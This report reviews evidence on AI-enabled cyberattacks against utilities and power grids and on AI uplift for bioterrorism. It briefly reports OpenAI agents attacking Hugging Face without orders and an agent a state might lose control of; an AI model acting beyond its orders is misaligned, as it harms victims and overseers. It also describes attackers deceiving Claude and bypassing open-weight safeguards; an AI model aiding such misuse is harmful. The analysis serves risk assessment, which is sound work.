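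The trend is less exact than these figures suggest. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also limits the computing a model may use on each task, which keeps results comparable but makes the models look weaker than they are. A separate group, Lyptus Research, ran different tests with the help of ten security professionals and found a similarly short doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

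AI that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily make attacks cheaper. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's April results that a human expert would carry out the 32-step attack more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview at the prices of the time. If this is right, AI had not yet reduced the cost of taking over a company network that spring. But the comparison was out of date by May, because a model that succeeds six times in ten needs half as many attempts per success as one that succeeds three times in ten. The comparison also covers only one network, and an attacker who wants to try 5,000 small utilities in a week cannot hire enough experts at any realistic price.

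The cost of an attack also depends on which models attackers can get. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot cut off someone who misuses it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

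Some attackers seem content with cheap models. Taiwanese researchers said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were launching more than twice as many attacks with AI as before, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg report summarised in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The hackers mostly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are less capable than the best American ones but cheaper and less likely to refuse. If the researchers are right, AI increased the number of attacks well before the best models became freely available.

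*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In 2025 the group chose about 30 targets and built a system that directed Anthropic's Claude model to break into them. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tasks but got into only a small number of the targets. It sometimes made up login details or presented public information as stolen secrets.

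Anthropic could see what the hackers asked its model to do, so it was well placed to judge how much of the work AI did. But it also had a commercial interest in making the model look powerful, and security researchers complained that its report omitted the technical details needed to check it. The failures matter less to a spy who will accept whatever they can get from 30 targets than to one who needs a particular target. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that AI reduces the labour per target, but weaker evidence that it helps against hard targets.

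In early 2026 a small, unidentified group used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to break into parts of the Mexican government and steal more than 150 gigabytes of data, according to the security company Gambit. The attackers seem to have been amateurs. They still had to do a lot of work, typing more than 1,000 instructions. Maschmeyer adds that a month earlier, hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much data from the same government without AI help.

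In January 2026 the attackers also targeted a Mexican water utility. AI had helped them steal government records, but even with its help they failed to reach the utility's controls. This shows why data theft is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage. One failure doesn't establish a lasting limit, however, especially as a model in AISI's later tests could complete a simulated industrial attack.

The weakest of this evidence is from Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. Three models produced a successful plan about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time. The best foreign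 open-weight model succeeded 36 percent of the time, and the best American open-weight model 5 percent.

Frenos sells protection against the danger it measured. It did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The models also received information about their targets, which a real attacker would have to collect. The tests measured only plans, which can be right on paper and still fail at the plant because of a wrong password or an engineer who notices something odd. An attacker using a model that is right a third of the time would also have to tell the good plans from the bad ones, and an amateur may not know enough to do that.

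### From test scores to expected damage

AI companies usually manage cyber risk with capability thresholds, adding precautions when a model's test results reach a certain level. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this doesn't measure the risk itself, since a test score doesn't show how much damage to expect or whether the precautions are sufficient. Their project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, tries to turn test scores into monetary estimates of annual damage.

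They began with nine kinds of attack and described each with four numbers: how many attackers attempt it, how often each attacker tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They then used past cases and intelligence about hackers to set a baseline for a world with little or no AI, and asked outside experts to check it.

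The researchers next estimated how each of the four numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and answered again. To make estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the range of each estimate and combined them, which produced a range of possible damage instead of one figure.

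Small increases in several factors can together cause a large increase in expected damage. In an invented example, ten attackers each try five times a year, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI increases the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success by a fifth each, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $10.4 million a year.

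In seven of the nine cases, estimated damage was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. It rose significantly further on the assumption that AI could solve every benchmark task. None of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. AI helped attackers most with breaking into systems, running malicious code and causing the final harm.

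Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The experts disagreed widely about how many more attackers and attempts AI would produce, the numbers that depend most on the cost of an attack. They agreed more about the chance of success. The language models' estimates of probabilities were similar to the experts', but their estimates of the increase in attackers and attempts were often much lower. The method is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. The results date from 2025, so they describe weaker AI systems than the ones AISI tested in 2026.

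### Detection and deception

AI also makes defence cheaper, so it could shift the offence-defence balance either way. That balance describes whether a given investment achieves more for the attacker or the defender.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by the main American scientific advisory body, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, partly because an attacker needs to find only one flaw in everything a defender has to protect. AI can also speed up much of an attacker's work, such as reconnaissance and the search for flaws. It is harder to speed up the work of defenders, who have to check whether an alarm is real, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything. Over the longer term, the National Academies think AI could give defenders the advantage, for instance through continuous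 automated monitoring and better-designed software, but only with sustained investment.

Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI already favours defence. Attackers have to sneak into a system and manipulate it unnoticed, he says, so they rely on deception, while defenders need to detect them. Today's AI models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at producing original and deceptive behaviour. He accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient but denies that it makes them more effective, meaning better at getting into a system, producing the result they want and avoiding discovery.

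He expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the stakes, because important targets tend to be large organisations with money for automated defence and plenty of data for it to use. GTG-1002 fits this view, because the hackers relied almost entirely on well-known tools that a well-equipped defender can recognise. The AI system XBOW also fits. It topped a leading ranking of hackers in June 2025, mostly by finding large numbers of fairly simple flaws.

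Maschmeyer and the National Academies disagree more about large utilities than small ones. Maschmeyer expects AI to benefit criminals and other small groups, and to do the most harm to organisations that cannot afford advanced defences. His view and the National Academies' argument both imply that AI leaves a town with one controller on the internet worse off. For a large utility with a security team, such as a national grid operator, Maschmeyer expects AI to make attacks harder, while the National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage for some time.

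Maschmeyer's article appeared on 8 April 2026, just before AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview. The model completed a long chain of different tasks, which counts against his claim that AI becomes less useful as an attack becomes more complex. The results do not test his claim about deception, because the simulated network had nobody to deceive. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, and Maschmeyer's case would be much weaker if models kept succeeding without setting off alarms.

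The two sides also disagree about how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. Zhuo and colleagues assume it does almost no harm, which is reasonable for a criminal targeting thousands of strangers. Against a well-defended company, a failure may reveal the attacker's methods and make the next attempt less likely to succeed. An attacker who needs to get into that company cannot make up for poor attacks by launching more of them.

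### Finding flaws and fixing them

Maschmeyer says that the technology suits defenders better, but that attackers may still win if organisations do not get faster at fixing the flaws that AI finds. A fast response is realistic for ordinary software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software before attackers did. When a phone or browser maker fixes a flaw, it can send the update to all its users.

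Updating software is difficult for water utilities. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the same model of controller may run different software at different plants and operate different pumps and treatment processes, so an update that works at one plant could stop another. The US standards agency NIST recommends testing an update offline or with the manufacturer, then installing it during a planned shutdown. But people need water all day, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some operators decline even vital security updates because they cannot shut down for long and cannot risk a failed installation.

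Other infrastructure has the same problem. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, reports that AI security researchers often assume they can test a system offline in a controlled environment, but operators have to keep old equipment running continuously and have little time for tests.

Finding software flaws faster does little for a utility unless it can also install fixes faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility installs a fix 300 days after the manufacturer announces it. Attackers also learn from the announcement where the flaw is. If they need 100 days to write a script that exploits it, the utility is exposed to that script for 200 days. If AI reduces the 100 days to one, the utility is exposed for 299. If AI also helps the manufacturer find the flaw a year sooner, the exposure starts a year earlier but lasts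 just as long. Finding the flaw early still helps if attackers would otherwise have discovered it first.

Many utilities could protect themselves without installing anything. The five agencies behind the August advisory urge owners to take their controllers off the internet and tighten control over who can log in. Either step would lower the attacker's chance of success, the factor with the largest effect in the calculation above. But some owners do not know that their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the connection. Small utilities also have few people to do the work. Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, told a conference that they typically have one to three technical employees who cover several jobs (MeriTalk, *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026).

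Defenders therefore also have a cost per target, and AI has so far done less to reduce it than to reduce the attackers' cost. At one week per system, checking all 53,000 community water systems would take one specialist more than 1,000 years. In August 2026 the White House and the state of Texas started Project Watershed 250, a pilot programme that offers utilities free assessments, tools and help with repairs. The Foundation for American Innovation wants the federal government to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on travelling specialists for plants without cybersecurity staff.

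Legal duties do not cover the smallest utilities. A 2018 law requires drinking-water systems with more than 3,300 users to review their risks and plan for emergencies, but it sets no minimum level of security. A bill introduced in 2025 would create binding standards, with fines of up to $25,000 a day. It has the same cut-off, which would leave out tens of thousands of systems, including many of the small ones that become worth attacking when attacks cost less.

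## Could an AI-enabled cyberattack become a catastrophe?

NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, July 2026) examines what an attack ten times as costly would involve. It is part of the *Threat Modeling* series from GovAI, a non-profit that researches how to govern AI. The power grid is a natural case to study because water pumps, phones, hospitals and payment systems all depend on it.

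GovAI estimates that $100 billion of economic damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Multiplying the number of people by the hours they spend without power gives a rough check, with the 2015 attack in Ukraine as the comparison:

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

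225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

The first figure is about 12,000 times the second. But a whole household or a factory may be counted as one customer. If each Ukrainian customer stood for 2.5 people, the ratio would drop to about 5,000. On the other hand, six hours was the longest anyone waited. If the average was three hours, the ratio would go back up to about 10,000, so GovAI's figure seems about right.

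The cost estimate, about $6 per person for each hour without power, also looks reasonable. In August 2003, a series of ordinary faults cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and official estimates of American losses ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. If people were without power for a day on average, that blackout cost between $3 and $8 per person per hour.

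### Why coordination is the hard part

GovAI looked at two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and keep it going.

In a cascading blackout, one part of the grid fails and its load shifts to neighbouring parts. Automatic protection disconnects those parts before they overload, which shifts the load again, and the failure spreads. Most of the equipment survives because it was disconnected in time, so operators can usually restore most of the power within a day or two. Attackers who want a week-long blackout have to keep interfering while operators try to restart the grid.

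Suppose a region has no power as long as 200 sites are out of action, and attackers want the blackout to last a week. If they do damage that takes a week to repair, 200 successful attacks are enough. If they only switch the sites off and engineers bring each one back in six hours, the attackers need 28 rounds of attacks, or 5,600 successes. By the second round, the engineers know what is happening and may have disconnected the computers and started operating the equipment by hand. Lasting damage is harder to do at each site, but attackers who can't do it need far more successful attacks.

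GovAI found no single technical bottleneck in either approach. Attackers are limited by their operational capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

Such an attack is difficult partly because the attackers have to stay hidden until they have got into most of their targets. If each site had a 2 percent chance of finding the intruders and warning everyone else, the attackers would have an 82 percent chance of staying hidden at ten sites, but only 13 percent at 100 sites and 0.2 percent at 300. The real odds are unknown and would vary from site to site. China's Volt Typhoon hackers stayed inside some American networks for at least five years, so secrecy on a fairly large scale is possible, although investigators eventually found them.

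The layout of the grid also limits how many people a single cascading failure can reach. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, more than 7,000 power plants in the continental United States feed three independent grids. Only the eastern grid serves enough people for one cascade to reach 100 million. It covers roughly half the country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

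Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) adds that solar panels and batteries are spreading power generation across many more places, so an attacker has to disrupt more targets. This helps less if the attacker can reach many of them at once. Energy companies called aggregators now control power from large numbers of these small sources, increasingly with AI, and breaking into one aggregator could be easier than breaking into thousands of homes.

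### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015) describes an older and better-known scenario of this kind, which the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies developed for Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Unidentified attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States on a summer day, and the grid around them collapses. This leaves 93 million people without power across fifteen states and Washington DC. About half the area has electricity again within three days, but parts of New York City go without it for up to two weeks. Lloyd's published three versions of the scenario, and GovAI's scenario is closest to the middle one.

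| Scenario | Generators damaged | Average time without power | Direct losses | Lost economic output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, standard version | 50 | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Lloyd's, slower recovery | 50 | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Lloyd's, extreme version | 100 | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |
| GovAI | Not fixed | About 7 days | $100 billion of economic damage in total | Not given separately |

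Newspapers tend to quote the figures in the last column, which run up to a trillion dollars and depend heavily on what happens after the power comes back. The blacked-out region produces 32 percent of American output, or about $60 billion over 3.8 days in 2015. The direct loss in the standard version is almost exactly that amount, as if the region had produced nothing during that time. The five-year loss is four times as large, so most of it comes from a slump that continues after the blackout. After a real blackout, factories and shops usually make up some of the lost work, so the direct losses are the better comparison with GovAI. The two estimates of direct losses are fairly close.

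Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable, but considers it likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to withstand. Taken literally, this means a chance of at least 0.5 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over 20 years. The lack of any such attack since 2015 is little evidence either way, because at 0.5 percent a year the chance of 11 years without one is 95 percent.

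Susan Lee, Michael Moskowitz and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the probability of the Lloyd's scenario in *Quantifying Improbability*. Stockton (2018), a colleague of theirs, cites the study in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*.

One in 200 may well be too high, because the attack depends on several conditions. The malware has to get into more than 100 sites and stay there for months. The few power companies that notice odd traffic have to mistake it for a fault and tell no one. Then the owners of undamaged generators have to leave them switched off for days because nobody understands what went wrong. All of this is believable, but if four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, all four will hold only one time in 16. Lloyd's itself warns insurers not to think of the threat as unlimited in scale.

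AI could help attackers meet some of these conditions, such as finding a way into each site, but it would do less to stop power companies from sharing information with each other.

### How many people would die

Lloyd's describes deaths from heat, road accidents and failed hospital generators but doesn't estimate how many. Three real blackouts, none caused by hackers, give a rough idea of the number.

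In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies in Texas. A University of Houston survey found that 69 percent of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by comparing total deaths with those in a normal February. Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, home to 3.3 million people, in September 2017. A Harvard-led survey found that households went without electricity for an average of 84 days between the hurricane and the end of that year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over roughly six months. The 2003 blackout lasted about a day in New York City, and a study found around 90 excess deaths there.

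In GovAI's scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week, which comes to 700 million person-days. The last column of the table shows how many people would die in that scenario at the death rate of each real blackout.

| Blackout | Person-days without power | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 person-days | Deaths at that rate in GovAI's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About 8 million | About 90 | 1.1 | About 8,000 |
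| Texas, 2021 | About 35 million | 246 to about 700 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 5,000 to 14,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 280 million | About 3,000 | 1.1 | About 7,500 |

The three rates are surprisingly similar, but partly by coincidence. About two-thirds of the deaths on the Texas list were from exposure to cold, which would be rare in a blackout in May. Maria wrecked homes and roads as well as power lines, so the loss of power accounts for only some of the deaths in Puerto Rico. A cyberattack would leave roads and buildings intact, but it would come without the days of warning that people get before a hurricane.

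The biggest unknown is how the size of a blackout would affect the death rate. Texas and New York had help from places that still had power, but a region of 100 million people would have much less outside help per person. Deaths might rise faster than the number of people affected, especially if hospitals ran out of generator fuel or cities ran out of clean water. Attackers could also wait for a heatwave. The death toll could therefore reach tens of thousands, although hundreds of thousands of deaths would probably require a longer or more severe collapse than GovAI describes.

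American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so 8,000 deaths would add about $100 billion to the damage.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* goes further, arguing that AI that can carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be a new superweapon, comparable in harm to nuclear weapons and possibly easier to acquire. At the rates above, a week-long blackout would kill perhaps a tenth as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, which killed between 70,000 and 140,000. The comparison with nuclear weapons would make more sense for repeated attacks on several kinds of infrastructure at once.

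Predictions of social collapse have less support. Lloyd's expects looting and general unrest by the second week. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. The 1977 New York blackout is a famous counterexample, with more than 1,600 shops looted in a single night, but it fell far short of a general breakdown of order.

### Who could do it, and who would

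GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. Outside active conflict, it expects fear of retaliation or escalation to hold them back. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command, told Axios' *The Big One* that states know the United States would respond, perhaps not only in cyberspace.

Nuclear weapons are part of that threat. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. A week-long blackout of a third of the country would presumably count as strategic-level damage.

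But fear of retaliation is weaker during a war, when the two sides are already attacking each other. Stockton argues that Russia or China would attack the grid for a larger political or military purpose, not simply to cause a blackout. In a regional crisis, for instance, they might try to cut power to the bases and ports that the United States needs to send forces abroad. This would not require cutting power to 100 million people, although that might happen if the attack spread further than intended. Kevin Mandia, founder of the cybersecurity company Mandiant, also expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry. He told Axios that it would make no sense to use up the best weapons on everything.

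Governments can also try to deter an attack by making it look useless. Since 2015, the US energy secretary has been able to give power companies emergency orders once the president declares a grid emergency. Stockton suggests drafting these orders in advance, so that companies can cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid and keep power flowing to military bases and major hospitals. An attacker who expects the bases to keep working has less reason to attack. Stockton acknowledges that leading scholars think this kind of deterrence is extraordinarily hard to achieve in cyberspace.

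Deterrence works badly on people who have little to lose or don't expect to be caught. Terrorists might want a nationwide blackout, but no terrorist group has shown anything close to the necessary skill. Criminals are closer to having the skill but have little reason to use it this way, because they couldn't collect a ransom from 100 million people without power. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the criminal group DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. It claimed to have disbanded about a week after the attack.

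CSIS suggests that AI may now let terrorist organisations and individuals launch large-scale attacks, citing AISI tests in which Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. That result shows considerable skill at individual tasks, but it is weak evidence that AI could run hundreds of operations at once. For now, the actors who could probably cause a $100 billion blackout have strong reasons not to. AI would increase the danger most by giving that ability to actors with weaker reasons for restraint, who probably lack it today.

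Iran is somewhere in between. Hackers linked to it seem willing to attack civilian equipment during a war, if the French government and the press reports about Britain are right. But their suspected attacks so far have been far smaller.

### When nobody knows who did it

A government can't retaliate with confidence until it knows who attacked. In the Lloyd's scenario, investigators take a year to understand the attack. Suspicion falls on a few hostile states, but nobody ever proves who was responsible. France took four weeks to blame Iran for the supermarket attack of October 2026, and American intelligence agencies reportedly still had low confidence in that conclusion. A four-week investigation would outlast a week-long blackout, and a president would face demands to respond long before it produced an answer.

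Retaliating against the wrong country could start a war, while not retaliating might encourage the next attacker. The seven former officials and security experts whom Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI systems carrying out attacks, detecting them and reporting on them to leaders. A leader who trusted such a report too much might order a strike.

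Any estimate that counts only the direct damage of a cyberattack has a serious gap, because it leaves out the risk that the attack starts a war. A war over who caused a blackout could be a catastrophe even if the blackout itself, costing $1 billion, was not. A group that wanted to start such a war would need much less skill than one that wanted to black out half of the eastern grid, because it would only have to cause a smaller outage and make somebody else look guilty.

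Nakasone suggested to Axios that a state with access to the systems behind food and water supplies could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. The state would have intended the break-in, and the victim would have no easy way to tell whether it had also intended the outage.

### Could AI supply the coordination?

Bahrami and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that coordination will remain an obstacle. They agree that cyberattacks have disappointed people who expected them to win wars. Russia's attacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine did limited damage, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. But Bahrami and colleagues think the limits come from how much human hackers can do. Analysts can study only so many targets, and a team can run only so many operations at once and needs time to prepare new tools after using the old ones. AI agents could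 loosen all these limits, because an attacker can run more copies of an agent without training more people.

They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers can disable equipment faster than engineers can restore it, damage that would normally last hours becomes effectively permanent. In the earlier example, no human team could plausibly carry out 5,600 successful attacks in a week, but thousands of agents working in parallel might. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also says future AI systems could carry out entire attacks at machine speed and scale. It adds that the most capable AI may cost too much for defenders to use on everything they protect, while attackers can afford to concentrate it on one part.

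Recent events support some of this. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, noted that nobody had reported an attack carried out entirely by AI, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Within months, Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's simulated company network, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without orders. Forecasts that assume AI can't carry out a long series of steps now look out of date.

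Even if attackers can run many attacks at once, they also have to predict how the whole grid will react, and they can't rehearse on the real one. If they misjudge which sites matter, the grid may keep running, and the operators will then be on guard. AI could help to simulate the grid, but the simulation's accuracy would depend on the attackers' information about equipment that thousands of companies set up in different ways.

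Copies of one AI system may also make the same mistakes and leave the same traces, so a company that finds one copy could tell everyone else what to look for. A larger attack would then be easier to discover. Maschmeyer has argued that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where improving one usually worsens the others. Bahrami and colleagues cite this trade-off and expect AI to overcome it. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents can supply speed more easily than control.

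The closest real test of whether a power grid can recover from attack involved missiles and drones. Russia's campaign to destroy Ukraine's electricity system began in 2014 and intensified in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) reports that Ukraine kept the grid from collapsing completely and kept critical services running, though with cuts in supply. Ukraine had years of practice and extensive foreign help. American utilities have had less practice, but they wouldn't have to repair the grid under bombardment unless the cyberattack came with a war.

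Several people who wrote *The End of the Gray Zone?*, including both lead authors, work for Dreadnode, which builds AI for hacking, or Cisco, which sells security products. Both companies stand to gain if governments take AI-enabled cyberwar more seriously. The paper's basic point about human limits doesn't depend on this, and GovAI reached a similar view of where the bottleneck is. How long the bottleneck will last is uncertain. Tests in which agents had to break into many defended networks and strike them all at a set time would be better evidence on this than another score on a single network.

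### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions against that particular attack. An AI system that could help low-skilled attackers black out 100 million people would likely pose more serious risks in other areas, and precautions against those risks should already be in place by then. It is unclear whether AI would increase the risk from the leading states at all, because they may already have the capacity and fear of the consequences holds them back.

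This argument depends on AI's abilities developing at roughly the same pace in different areas. That is plausible, since planning and managing hundreds of operations is a general skill with many harmful uses. But a developer might train a model heavily on hacking while removing other dangerous knowledge from it. An attack on the grid could then be among the first dangers the model posed.

GovAI regards attacks that do $10 billion of damage as qualitatively easier, and thinks they may provide more useful capability thresholds. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to a blackout of 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The one-day version is fairly similar to the 2003 blackout, which began with ordinary faults. An attacker who started a similar cascade would not need to hold the grid down afterwards, which removes much of the coordination problem. The blackout would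 still cause about 1,200 times as many person-hours without power as the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

Some attacks could cause $10 billion in damage without touching the power grid. NotPetya did so by spreading from one victim to the next on its own. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines the risk that AI will help attackers build more such worms.

A lower threshold would also give a warning in time to act. A developer that waited for evidence that a model could cause $100 billion in damage might already have released one that could cause a tenth as much. More groups could plausibly carry out an attack of that smaller size, so AI has more room to increase the risk. GovAI still considers the larger scenario useful for understanding how attacks on infrastructure work, including less damaging ones.

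## How does AI-enabled bioterrorism differ from cyberwar?

The week-long blackout in GovAI's scenario might kill 5,000 to 14,000 people. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, either directly or through the disruption around it. There is no evidence that anyone released the virus on purpose, but the pandemic shows roughly how much harm a contagious pathogen can do.

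Once someone releases a contagious pathogen, the people who catch it spread it without further work by the attacker, whereas hackers who want to black out another city have to break into another set of networks. If ten people catch the pathogen at first and each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection adds about 10,000 cases and the twentieth about 10 million. This describes only the early growth, because epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another.

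Pathogens and some malware, such as NotPetya, can spread by themselves. But a company can wipe an infected computer and reinstall its software, while nobody can recall a released pathogen, which would probably reach the attacker's own country eventually. A pathogen also kills people directly, whereas most malware harms them only indirectly, by stopping something they need.

Some biological weapons are not contagious. People with anthrax almost never infect others, so the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 could harm only people exposed to the spores. The harm from such an attack depends on how much material the attacker makes and spreads, much as with a chemical weapon. Most of the fear about AI and mass death concerns contagious pathogens.

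### Which barriers AI could lower

A would-be bioterrorist must want to kill a great many people, know how to make a suitable pathogen, obtain the materials, have the practical skill to produce it, and release it effectively. An attempt usually fails if any of these is missing.

AI has made the most obvious difference to knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge of how to fix failed laboratory experiments, which is hard to look up. In April 2025, virologists with PhDs scored 22.1 percent on average on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

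People don't get the full benefit of this knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. But the novices with LLMs scored only 28 percent on the virology test, Hindustan Times reports. That is about half what the latest models score alone, though some of the gap may come from comparing different models.

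AI's effect on hands-on skill is harder to judge. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't do the lab work. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps a lot with research and planning, but that most of the later steps are physical work that takes years of practice.

Obtaining materials and releasing a biological agent also involve physical work, although AI could help someone plan both. Governments can make materials harder to get, and in late 2026 the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. AI might increase the number of attempts, even though it doesn't give people a motive for mass murder, if people who had dismissed the idea as impossible came to think it feasible.

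### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, with their safety filters switched off.

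The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no scientific instruction. Their five tasks resembled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Hong and colleagues had registered their main question in advance, which was how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

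The other results slightly favored the LLM group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

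They then combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that LLMs made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The same statistical model estimated that LLMs made a novice 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task, which gives nearly 3, would overstate the estimated effect.

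### What the trial can exclude

This null result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The LLM group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the rate would have risen to about 17 percent, and the chance of detecting the effect would have been 73 percent.

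The result does rule out the idea that mid-2025 AI could turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the LLM group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the LLM group would have succeeded, but only four did, and chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. But the forecasters' main mistake was to underestimate how hard the work would be for everyone. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial can't rule that out.

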